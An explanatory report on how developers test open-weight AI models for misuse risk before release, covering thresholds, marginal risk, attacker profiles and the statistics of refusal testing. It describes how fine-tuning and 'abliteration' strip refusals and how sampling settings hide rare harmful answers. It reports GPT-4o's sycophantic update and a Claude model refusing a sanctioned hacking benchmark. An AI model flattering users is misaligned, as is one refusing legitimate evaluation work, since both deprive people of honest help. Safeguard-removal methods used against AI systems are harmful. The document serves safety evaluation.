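# Testing open-weight AI models before release: fixed safety tests, probabilistic risk assessment and staged deployment

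## What open weights change, and three ways to test before release

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing the next fragment. Its weights are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that then determine how the model turns input into output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. Before releasing such a model, a careful developer tests whether it could give someone real help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers of closed models, which stay on the company's own computers, run many of the same tests, but they can correct most mistakes after release, which developers of open-weight models mostly cannot do.

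### Weights, fine-tuning, refusals and filters

Publishing a model's weights means putting a file on a website. In August 2025, OpenAI published two models under a permissive licence. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The finished model has 116.8 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB download and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller one runs on as little as 16 GB. Anyone who downloads either model can use it without paying for its training.

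Most developers of open-weight models keep the training code and data private, although people often call these models open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, distinguishes seven levels of access. At the first level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next three, people can use it through an app, through a programming interface (API) that connects their own software to the company's servers, or through an API that also lets them fine-tune the model. At the fifth, they can download the weights. The last two levels also include the data and code, one with restrictions on use and one without.

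Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. Businesses use it to adapt a general model to tasks such as legal drafting or medical notes, and developers use it to shape a model's behaviour before release. In refusal training, for example, developers reward the model for refusing harmful requests and penalise it for complying, until it refuses them by default. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so it is copied along with them. OpenAI gave the gpt-oss models refusal training. Before that, it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of their training text so that the models would learn less of it.

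An external filter is a separate program that reads the user's request before the model receives it, or the answer before the user does, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Refusal training, data filtering and external filters are all safeguards, meaning measures intended to stop a model from helping with harm. When a company runs the model on its own servers, all of its safeguards apply to every request.

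### What the developer gives up

Anyone who downloads a model can choose what software runs with it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists this first among the reasons open-weight models are hard to manage: developers can usefully publish filters with the weights, but users can trivially leave them out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that filters still protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and that other companies can build them into products. But testing a model together with its filter doesn't show what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker will run the model without the filter.

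The attacker can also change the model itself. Any such change is called tampering, whether it is done by fine-tuning, editing chosen weights directly, or pruning (deleting parts of the network). Tampering can remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and it can add skills that the released model lacked. Casper and colleagues conclude that with enough fine-tuning on enough data a user can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only make this harder. A model's tamper resistance is how much effort, data and money it takes to do so. Testers therefore need to fine-tune the model as a hostile user might, which is called adversarial fine-tuning. Researchers have also broken the safeguards of closed models, through the fine-tuning interfaces that some companies sell.

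People can also weaken a model's safeguards without bad intent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI with the model developer Z.AI, cites evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. According to the framework, serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of deliberate misuse at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. That argument is reasonable for the very largest models but weak for gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one processor. It also applies mainly to the first person to tamper with a model, who can pass the altered version on to others who need only run it.

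Two OpenAI releases a little over three months apart show how releasing open weights removes a developer's power to recall a model. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had seen by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version for everyone. The restoration took about 24 hours. Users did not have to do anything, and they could not have kept the faulty version.

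OpenAI has no such option for gpt-oss-120b. The model card states that once the weights are released, determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass refusals or optimise them for harm, and OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. Casper and colleagues, who contrast the model with GPT-4o, put its downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. If OpenAI had found a fault as serious as GPT-4o's, it could have published corrected weights and asked people to switch. A hosting site can also take a model down, which deters casual users and slows its spread but doesn't remove copies that people already hold or have posted elsewhere.

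Developers also lose the ability to monitor use when they release a model's weights. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company could do this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that it oversees. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, the developer has no account to ban and no log of use. This also does less obvious but lasting harm to risk assessment, because without records of how people use released models, nobody can accumulate the data needed to judge whether the last release was a mistake.

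Finally, modified versions spread alongside the original. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes a model whose refusals somebody has removed. Many of these search results may be near-duplicates that hardly anyone uses, but the count suggests that people who want to misuse a model seldom have to modify it themselves. The evidence is much firmer for one type of harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Ordinary flaws also spread, because companies that build products on an open-weight model inherit its weaknesses, and the developer can offer them a fix but cannot install it.

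### Three ways to test, and where their names come from

Model M is a hypothetical open-weight model. Before publishing it, the developer wants to know whether it would help people break into computer systems. All numbers given for Model M are illustrative.

The developer's most familiar option is a deterministic safety evaluation, which tests the model in fixed, chosen scenarios under stated assumptions against a pass-or-fail limit. For example, the developer might assemble a set of hacking exercises, fix the tools and time that Model M gets for each, and decide beforehand how many solved exercises would be too many. That number is a threshold, a limit set before testing that changes the release decision when the model crosses it. The evaluation shows whether the model stays within the limit in those cases, but not how often anyone would attempt such an attack or how much damage would follow.

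The name comes from nuclear engineering. The glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that writes safety standards for the industry, defines deterministic analysis as analysis that uses a single numerical value for each key parameter, treated as certain, and so produces a single value as its result (IAEA, 2022). For a reactor, engineers pick a type of accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, calculate how much radioactive material would escape, and compare that amount with an acceptance criterion. They don't consider how likely the pipe is to break. Their inputs may be best estimates or deliberately pessimistic values.

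The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Deterministic (probabilistic)* describes the accidents under study as a "predetermined bounding subset" of the possible ones, meaning that they are severe enough to cover those left out. An engineer can often support such a claim with physics, since a plant that survives the largest pipe break should also survive many smaller ones. Developers have no comparable argument for a language model. If Model M fails fifty hacking exercises, its developer still has to guess whether it would fail a fifty-first. In the GPT-4o episode, a mild example of this problem, OpenAI's test results before launch generally looked good, but none of the tests that governed the launch tracked sycophancy.

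In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts start by listing the ways harm could come about, then estimate how likely and how severe each one is. The IAEA calls this probabilistic safety assessment and recognises three levels of it for reactors. At the first, analysts estimate how often the fuel would be damaged. At the second, they add the behaviour of the containment building and estimate how often radioactive material would escape. At the third, they estimate the consequences for the public.

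A loose version of the method for Model M would estimate, in order, how often people would attempt intrusions with its help, how often those attempts would get past the victims' defences, and how much damage would result. The method's weakness here is a lack of data. Reactor analysts can draw on long operating records of pumps and valves, but Model M's developer has few comparable records, partly because nobody can monitor the open-weight models already in circulation.

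Nuclear regulators use both methods. Canada's regulator, the CNSC, describes them as complementary, and Hellström (2018) notes in *What is Risk and What is Safety?* that deterministic analyses already draw on the frequencies of events. However, the IAEA defines an accident as an unintended event, whereas the main concern with Model M is people who intend harm and will try something else when their first attempt fails. The agency's glossary treats malicious acts separately, under nuclear security, where planners specify a postulated adversary and design protection against it. A developer that applies the accident methods to misuse also has to specify an adversary.

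"Deterministic" also has a second meaning, which confuses people who work on AI. A language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software around it normally uses those probabilities to draw one at random. The same question can therefore produce different answers. An engineer can instead set the software to take the most likely fragment every time, which makes the answer nearly repeatable. Machine-learning engineers call this deterministic output. The IAEA glossary has a separate entry close to this sense, "deterministic behaviour", for a system in which the same inputs always produce the same outputs.

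The two meanings of "deterministic" are independent. If Model M's developer runs each hacking exercise a hundred times with random sampling and compares the success rate with a threshold, the outputs are random. The evaluation is still deterministic in the nuclear sense, because the developer chose the scenarios and did not estimate how likely they are. Testing only the model's most likely answer can be a serious mistake, because a model that refuses in that answer may comply in a less likely one, and an attacker can keep asking.

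Staged deployment, the remaining approach, is the only one that involves real users. The developer widens access in steps, deciding at each one whether to continue, and publishes the weights last, if at all. Model M might go first to a few vetted security researchers, then to customers who use it through an API with logging, and only then to everyone. At each stage the developer sees how people use the model, including in ways no tester thought to try. Casper and colleagues add that staging gives the developer time to adjust the safeguards and the release plan.

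The GPT-4o update shows that a limited trial can miss a problem if its operators are measuring something else. Before the full rollout, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it by the company's measures, such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the measurements and recognised the fault only after the update had reached everyone. Because the model was closed, the problem lasted only a few days. If the full rollout had been a release of weights, the discovery would have come too late to matter much.

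### What openness is worth

Publishing weights also has benefits. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, which most universities, small companies and poorer countries cannot afford. With open weights they can study a strong model, adapt it to a language that commercial developers neglect, or run it on their own machines, which keeps data such as patients' records off foreign servers. Independent researchers can check a developer's claims, and some safety research, particularly work on a model's internals, requires the weights. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose release let outsiders do safety research on a system close to the frontier. Tse and colleagues argue that openness also spreads the ability to build and govern AI beyond a few rich companies and countries.

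For a model that might help hackers, the most relevant benefit of open weights is to defenders. When AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on advanced closed models had mistaken its reverse engineering for an attack and blocked it. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. Within days, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed with the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests in the answer. The Hugging Face case shows that the defensive benefit is real, but one incident is little evidence of how large that benefit is compared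 with the help attackers get.

Whether the benefits of open release outweigh the risks depends heavily on how capable the model is. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits may outweigh the additional risk, but the report says this only about models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, and even then it depends on the decision-maker's tolerance for risk. Fewer new models clearly fall into that category. The report put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi K3, has since reported that its model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, while still trailing the top closed models overall.

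The usual basis for comparison is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If an attacker could do just as well with a model already on Hugging Face, publishing Model M adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for any one release, but each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small, individually acceptable increases can add up to a large one.

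## Setting the question: threats, baselines and limits

A developer cannot estimate marginal risk until it has decided which harm it is worried about, who might cause it, and which existing models to compare with its own. It also needs to decide what result would stop the release. If it makes these decisions after seeing the scores, it can pick whichever comparison makes its model look safe, perhaps without noticing. Medical researchers guard against this by writing an analysis plan before a trial begins, and Zhang (2026) proposes similar plans for AI tests in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University.

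### The harm and the people who might cause it

Nearly all the AI companies that publish safety policies set limits for misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for offensive hacking. Tse and colleagues adopt a wider set of limits from a companion framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which also covers large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over an AI system. However, they leave loss of control off their list of risks to assess, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Each domain needs its own tests. Model M's developer is testing only for hacking, so even a perfect result would give no information about biological risks.

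Not every open-weight model needs this much work. Tse and colleagues apply their framework only to models near the frontier in some dangerous domain. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues that the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ too much in capability and risk for a single rule to make sense.

Companies are much vaguer about who might misuse a model. In April 2026 Zhang copied every description of an attacker from the published policies of twelve developers. For hacking, Amazon's policy refers to a moderately skilled person with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject, and Google DeepMind's refers to well-resourced state actors. The coding start-up Magic gives the most specific description, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe any attackers. Major open-weight developers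 such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

Test results depend on the kind of attacker testers imitate. Testers who give a model five attempts at each hacking exercise are imitating someone short of time or money, while those who give it a hundred are imitating someone patient. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they had larger computing budgets, so earlier tests with small budgets had underestimated what an attacker could achieve.

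Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five levels. The levels for money run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and those for time from under a day to over six months. Zhang based the money levels on what real attackers have spent. The September 11 attacks, which cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, fall in the third level, and the Conti ransomware gang's campaigns fall in the fourth, between $1 million and $10 million.

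One of Zhang's worked examples is close to what Model M's developer has to worry about. Five criminals who want quick money have between $50,000 and $1 million and up to a week. They use AI tools well but know little about their target. Zhang suggests testing over several connected sessions whether a model speeds up their research and lowers the skill an attack requires. A lone microbiologist with months to spare calls for a different test, because they already know the facts and would want help with planning.

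The levels are less precise than they look. Zhang grades the criminals' AI skill as advanced and their infrastructure as dedicated, meaning they own and control it, but the description calls their skill intermediate and their infrastructure rented. Two testers could easily grade the same gang differently. But using levels would let them see where they disagreed, which they couldn't do if both had written "moderately skilled".

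### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues sort possible misusers into four tiers by what they can do to the weights. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on existing software and published jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying. Skilled developers have one machine and public tools for fine-tuning and editing models. Professional teams can fully fine-tune a model and build agents, which are software that lets the model carry out many steps by itself. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

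A company that runs a closed model can choose who uses it. Once a model's weights are published, anyone can use it, and skilled users can share modified versions with everyone else. To find out what an ordinary user could do, testers should therefore give that user the most dangerous version that someone with more money and skill might share, rather than the original model.

Tse and colleagues use four dimensions to set a threshold. One is threat source, which covers these actors as well as accidental causes such as a faulty integration. Deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including its rules and oversight. For open weights this could be a hospital, a bank or a private project in any country, and the developer may never find out. Enabling capability is what the model can do that a particular harm requires. Tse and colleagues concentrate on bottlenecks, the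 abilities without which the harm couldn't happen, and want developers to measure what a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for instance because its companies secure their software or its DNA suppliers screen their orders.

The first three dimensions (environment, source and capability) determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds the resilience, so the same model could be acceptable at one time and unacceptable at another. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement across the four dimensions rather than a formula. The companion framework guides that judgement with red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning of them.

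They also argue that the capability threshold above which a company withholds a model may need to be lower for open weights to keep the risk the same. When a company releases a closed model below its threshold, it relies partly on monitoring, account bans and filters to catch misuse. Publishing the weights removes those controls and lets many more people modify the model, so the same capability brings a higher probability of harm.

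How much lower the limit should be for an open-weight model depends on how well the controls on closed models work. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that customers have overridden safety training through closed models' fine-tuning interfaces, and the more often this happens, the smaller the difference between the two limits should be. They also think that open communities may find threats early enough for developers to raise their thresholds over time. A developer that already measures a model after hostile fine-tuning shouldn't lower the limit again because hostile users can fine-tune it, since that would count the same danger twice. The loss of monitoring and the larger number of potential attackers would still justify a lower limit.

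After assessing the risk, the developer places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the original model and for versions that others might modify, including maliciously. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take extra measures, so the developer restricts access to vetted researchers, approved users or API customers. Z.AI did this at first with its GLM-5.3. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and reassesses the model.

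A developer can't check users' identities or filter their requests once they have downloaded the weights, so for an open-weight model the yellow zone mostly means waiting to publish or publishing to fewer people. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer can't withdraw it and has to rely on hosting platforms, defenders and the rest of society to limit the damage. The scheme's main weakness is that each developer makes its own holistic judgement, so two developers could put the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed the scheme.

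### Marginal risk or an absolute limit

A developer can set an absolute limit and withhold any model that scores above it, whatever other companies have published. It can instead use a marginal-risk test and publish the model if the release would add little to what attackers can already do.

One argument for the marginal test is that withholding a model prevents almost no harm if attackers can already download an equally capable one, and it denies the benefits to everyone else. The test also helps a developer decide how much checking to do. Tse and colleagues recommend outside audits and the most intensive evaluation for releases that exceed the best closed models, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter tests for those well below them. Comparing two models on the same exercises is also easier than predicting how much damage either would cause.

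The risk added by releasing an open model depends heavily on the baseline. An open model that merely matches the best closed one may still add risk, because people who attack with the closed model have to get past its filters and risk losing their accounts. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much more risk open weights pose than closed ones. Comparing two open models is easier if testers treat them alike. Fine-tuning only their own model for hacking would exaggerate the added risk, and fine-tuning only the rival would understate it.

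Developers also need to assume the same attacker. Without a shared description of that attacker, Zhang writes, each developer measures a change "against a different zero". Zhang compares them to the agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social record. Six of these agencies each chose their own attributes to measure, and the correlations between their ratings ranged from only 0.38 to 0.71.

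Using the latest models as the baseline also creates a problem, because the baseline rises. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this approach a moving target and object that OpenAI applied its own framework without outside oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

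Suppose every developer publishes a model only if it is at most 5% more capable than the best open model before it. If each release is the full 5% more capable, the gains compound. The tenth release is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times as capable as the starting model, and the fifteenth is more than twice as capable, although every developer has followed the rule.

A 63% rise in capability could increase harm by much less than 63% if defences improve in the meantime. It could also increase harm by much more, because a novice may get little use from a model that can do nine of an attack's ten steps, but a lot from a slightly better one that can do all ten.

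When a developer in the middle of the field holds back a model, another will often publish something similar, so someone who favours the marginal test could reply that each developer is still reasoning correctly. This argument is weaker for the developer with the best open model, since the next advance might not come for months without it. It also leaves the accumulated risk in place. Because others can publish similar models, one company cannot solve the problem alone, which is why Özcan and colleagues want shared standards with clear thresholds for open release.

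One remedy is to freeze the baseline at a certain date, so that all ten releases share one 5% allowance. But the frozen baseline goes out of date, and a developer may then withhold a model that is weaker than several already on the internet. An absolute limit has the same drawback once any rival releases a model that exceeds it, and someone has to justify the number. Tse and colleagues take a looser approach, asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release.

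A developer can also combine the two by applying a marginal test below an absolute ceiling, which limits how far small increases in risk can add up. This works only if the ceiling also applies to models that pass the marginal test. Otherwise, once one company released a model above the ceiling, others could do the same by showing that their models added little risk.

The plan also has to cover inconclusive results. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged that month that even after extensive evaluation it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer that plans only for passes and failures will have to improvise in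 such a case, probably close to its launch date.

### The July 2026 letter and its critics

These choices became a public dispute in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the debut of Kimi K3 prompted companies to defend open weights while the Trump administration was considering action against such models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Microsoft led the effort, an open letter for which Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 signatories in *Fortune* on July 24. The count soon passed 70, and it exceeded 270 by August 3. OpenAI signed later than the first companies (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

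Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of what they publish, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues against prohibition partly because defenders need capable models and partly because relying on a few closed models, which it calls single points of failure, is dangerous. It also supports rigorous evaluation and wants governments to invest in shared tools for it.

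They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and do not name a level of capability at which a developer should keep its weights private. Requiring demonstrated harm is sensible for a product that its maker can recall. With open weights, the harm that shows a limit is needed may come from a model already on thousands of computers, and the new limit would apply only to its successors.

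Three days after the letter, Dario Amodei published his reply on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted governments to require that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, be tested before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment risk means that a model might pursue aims its developers didn't intend). He wrote that whether open weights add risk, and whether anyone can reduce it, should "emerge from testing".

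Amodei disputed specific claims in the letter rather than openness in general. Apart from the point about safeguards, he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing a defence takes years. The argument is much less persuasive for hacking, where defenders can often fix a flaw soon after they find it. The letter makes a general claim about defenders, but the balance between attack and defence has to be judged separately for each domain.

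Like the signatories, Amodei gave no number. Astral Codex Ten's August 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* called his statement ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber skills. The definition of "dangerous" will therefore soon determine whether real models are released.

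The essayist found nobody openly leading a campaign for a ban and did not want one yet, because they expected governments to act quickly after the first serious AI-assisted crimes. This argument is more convincing for hacking, which happens constantly and would give plenty of warning, than for biological attacks. As the essayist acknowledges, biological attacks are so rare that AI might become far more useful to attackers before anyone tries one. In both cases, governments could stop later releases but could not recall the models that had prompted them to act.

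Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, goes further than Amodei. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* quotes him as saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", which is in tension with Amodei's wish to let testing decide. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, replied that people can fix the vulnerabilities they can see in open models. This is a good answer for bugs, but it doesn't help when the worry is that the model is good at hacking, since the users who benefit from that ability have no reason to remove it.

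There is also a dispute about motives. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute thinks many people in the closed laboratories sincerely hold their safety views, but points out that cheaper rivals threaten their companies. The letter's signatories have interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers to run them. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger is the harm government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. That concern doesn't prevent a developer from setting a limit for its own releases.

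### Model M's plan

Model M's developer writes its plan before it runs any tests. It compares Model M with Model B, an invented rival that is the best open-weight model available on the planning date. Testers fine-tune both models for hacking on the same budget, then give them the same 100 hacking exercises. Each model gets ten attempts at each exercise, which counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. All the figures are illustrative.

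| Part of the plan | Setting for Model M (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Harm | Breaking into the computer systems of small and medium-sized organisations |
| Attacker 1 | A novice with $1,000 and one week, using the most capable modified version that others have shared |
| Attacker 2 | A criminal group of five with $100,000 and one month, able to fine-tune the model and build tools around it |
| Outside the plan | State intelligence services |
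| Baseline | Model B, which solves 40 of the 100 exercises after fine-tuning |
| Green: publish the weights | Model M's highest score is 42 or lower |
| Yellow: restrict access and review | Model M's highest score is 43 to 49, or the tests are inconclusive |
| Red: withhold the weights | Model M's highest score is 50 or higher |

The green limit of 42 is the marginal test, set 5% above Model B's score of 40. The red limit of 50 is absolute. Outside security specialists told the developer that a model scoring about 60 would let a novice carry out intrusions that now need a trained person. The developer would use 60 as the limit for a closed model that it could monitor. It chose 50 for published weights because it would lose the ability to monitor their use and because attackers might have more money than the plan assumes.

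Such attackers exist. Zhang puts large-scale malicious fine-tuning at $1 million to $10 million, far above the criminal group's $100,000. The developer excluded state services because they have their own experts and would gain the least. But Google DeepMind's policy names such actors, so a reviewer could reasonably object to the exclusion.

Under a marginal rule alone, with a baseline that moved each time, successive releases could climb from 40 to about 49 at the fourth and 51 at the fifth. The developer therefore commits to comparing its later models with Model B as well as with the newest rival, and to keeping the red limit even if another company's open model passes it first. That commitment could force it to withhold a model that would not add to the danger. It accepts this because otherwise the least careful company would set the limit for everyone.

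The gap between 40 and 42 is harder to justify because luck alone could produce a difference of two exercises. The developer therefore cannot tell from a single run of the set whether Model M belongs in the green or yellow zone.

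## Running fixed tests on the model as it will ship

Testers usually begin with the version the developer intends to publish, with its refusal training in place. They run capability tests, which measure what the model can do, and refusal tests, which measure whether it declines harmful requests. A model that refuses a hacking exercise scores zero, just like a model that tries and fails, so testers have to record refusals separately. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 refused hacking tasks from SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, so consistently that the testers could not finish the benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

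### Choosing the tests and fixing the settings

Many hacking tests use capture-the-flag challenges. The tester hides a secret piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to break in and read it. A program can then score the result without human judgement. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a suite of 50 such challenges supplied by the security company Irregular. Beam's developer rates cyber risk as Limited if the model causes no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders, and as Critical if it contributes decisively to a severe attack that existing open models could not have made possible. Someone still has to decide how many flags amount to a material shift, which is why Model M's developer set numerical limits.

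Refusal tests are harder to score because a model can partly help. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts public tests under the risks named in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. It fails a model that walks the requester through a harmful task, even if the model adds a warning. The criterion is whether the answer leaves the requester more capable than general knowledge would. The dashboard gives an average and a worst-case score. The worst-case score is more relevant to Model M because attackers will look for the kind of request that works.

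The same suite includes legitimate security questions that a model should answer. Without them, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score despite being useless to defenders. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks and reserving the most expensive safety tests for only some models. For an open-weight model, a good refusal score should not offset a high capability score, because users can remove the refusals without losing the capability.

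Before the first run, Model M's developer also fixes everything else that could affect the results.

| Setting | Model M (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Capability test | The 100 hacking exercises in the plan, ten attempts at each |
| Tools and budget | A command line, no internet access, and 1 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt |
| Refusal test | 300 different harmful hacking requests, one answer to each |
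| Sampling | The settings recommended to users, then a second run with no unlikely fragments excluded |
| Scoring | Flags for the exercises; two human graders for the requests |
| Pass mark | The plan's limits for the exercises; no harmful answers to the requests |

The rule for counting successes can greatly change a score. Suppose Model M has a 5% chance of solving an exercise on each attempt. If the developer gives credit when any of ten attempts succeeds, the model has about a 40% chance of getting credit (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). If the developer averages the attempts instead, the exercise contributes 5% on average. Scores calculated in these two ways are not comparable. Counting any success is right when the concern is an attacker who can easily retry, while averaging is better for judging how reliable the model is.

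### How much of a score is luck

Suppose the unmodified Model M solves 36 of the 100 exercises. The developer could have chosen many other exercises, so this score is an estimate. Its standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically strays by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share solved and n is the number of exercises. Here it is √(0.36 × 0.64/100), or about 4.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 46%, which covers most of the plan's yellow zone as well as its green one.

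The plan's green limit is only two exercises above Model B's score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 40% and 42%, testers would need about 9,500 exercises per model if each model got different ones. They would need fewer if both models got the same exercises, because only those on which the models disagree help to show a difference. If the models disagree on one exercise in ten, about 2,000 shared exercises are enough, which is still twenty times as many as the developer has.

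The limit of 42 is therefore a convention that the developer can follow consistently, but meeting it cannot show that Model M adds less than 5% to what Model B can do. A more cautious developer could require the top of the confidence interval to stay below the red limit of 50, which with 100 exercises would mean a score of 40 or lower.

Refusal tests raise a different statistical problem, because the failures that matter may be rare. Suppose Model M gives no harmful answers to the 300 requests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 1%, so the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians often use the shortcut 3/n, where n is the number of requests, which gives the same answer.

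A model that gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time, well within that bound, would pass the 300-request test about 22% of the time. But a user who automated 500 attempts on their own computer would have a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92). To keep that user's chance of success below 5%, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000, and the developer would need roughly 30,000 requests without a failure to show that the rate was that low.

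The 92% figure is based on a user who draws 500 requests from the same mixture that the developer tested. Someone who repeats one request may have a lower chance of success, since the model may refuse that request every time even if it fails on others. A skilled attacker may have a much higher chance by learning from each refusal.

Turning off random sampling, so that Model M gives only its most likely answer, can hide these rare failures without making the model safer. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that such tests falsely indicated success in both alignment and unlearning (training a model to forget chosen material). It proposes measures that give high-probability guarantees about the whole range of a model's outputs.

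It also improves unlearning under random sampling, partly by adjusting temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks unlikely pieces of text. Developers of closed models can set the temperature for every user, but this offers no protection against misuse of open-weight models, because whoever runs the model chooses the temperature.

Ordinary sampling settings can also hide rare failures. According to Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8*, the developer Z.AI used a temperature of 1.0 and a top_p of 0.95 in its own reasoning tests of GLM-5.2. A top_p of 0.95 limits the software to the most likely fragments that together make up 95% of the probability. Suppose Model M starts its reply with a refusal 99.5% of the time and with a helpful opening 0.5% of the time. At this setting the software never selects the helpful opening, so the test finds no failures. A user who sets top_p to 1 gets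 the helpful opening about once in 200 tries. Model M's developer therefore runs the refusal test a second time without excluding unlikely fragments.

### The outside tests of GLM-5.2

Two government institutes and at least two private organisations tested GLM-5.2, but only after Z.AI published the weights on June 16, 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, finished its work 22 days later and published the results on July 17 (CAISI, 2026).

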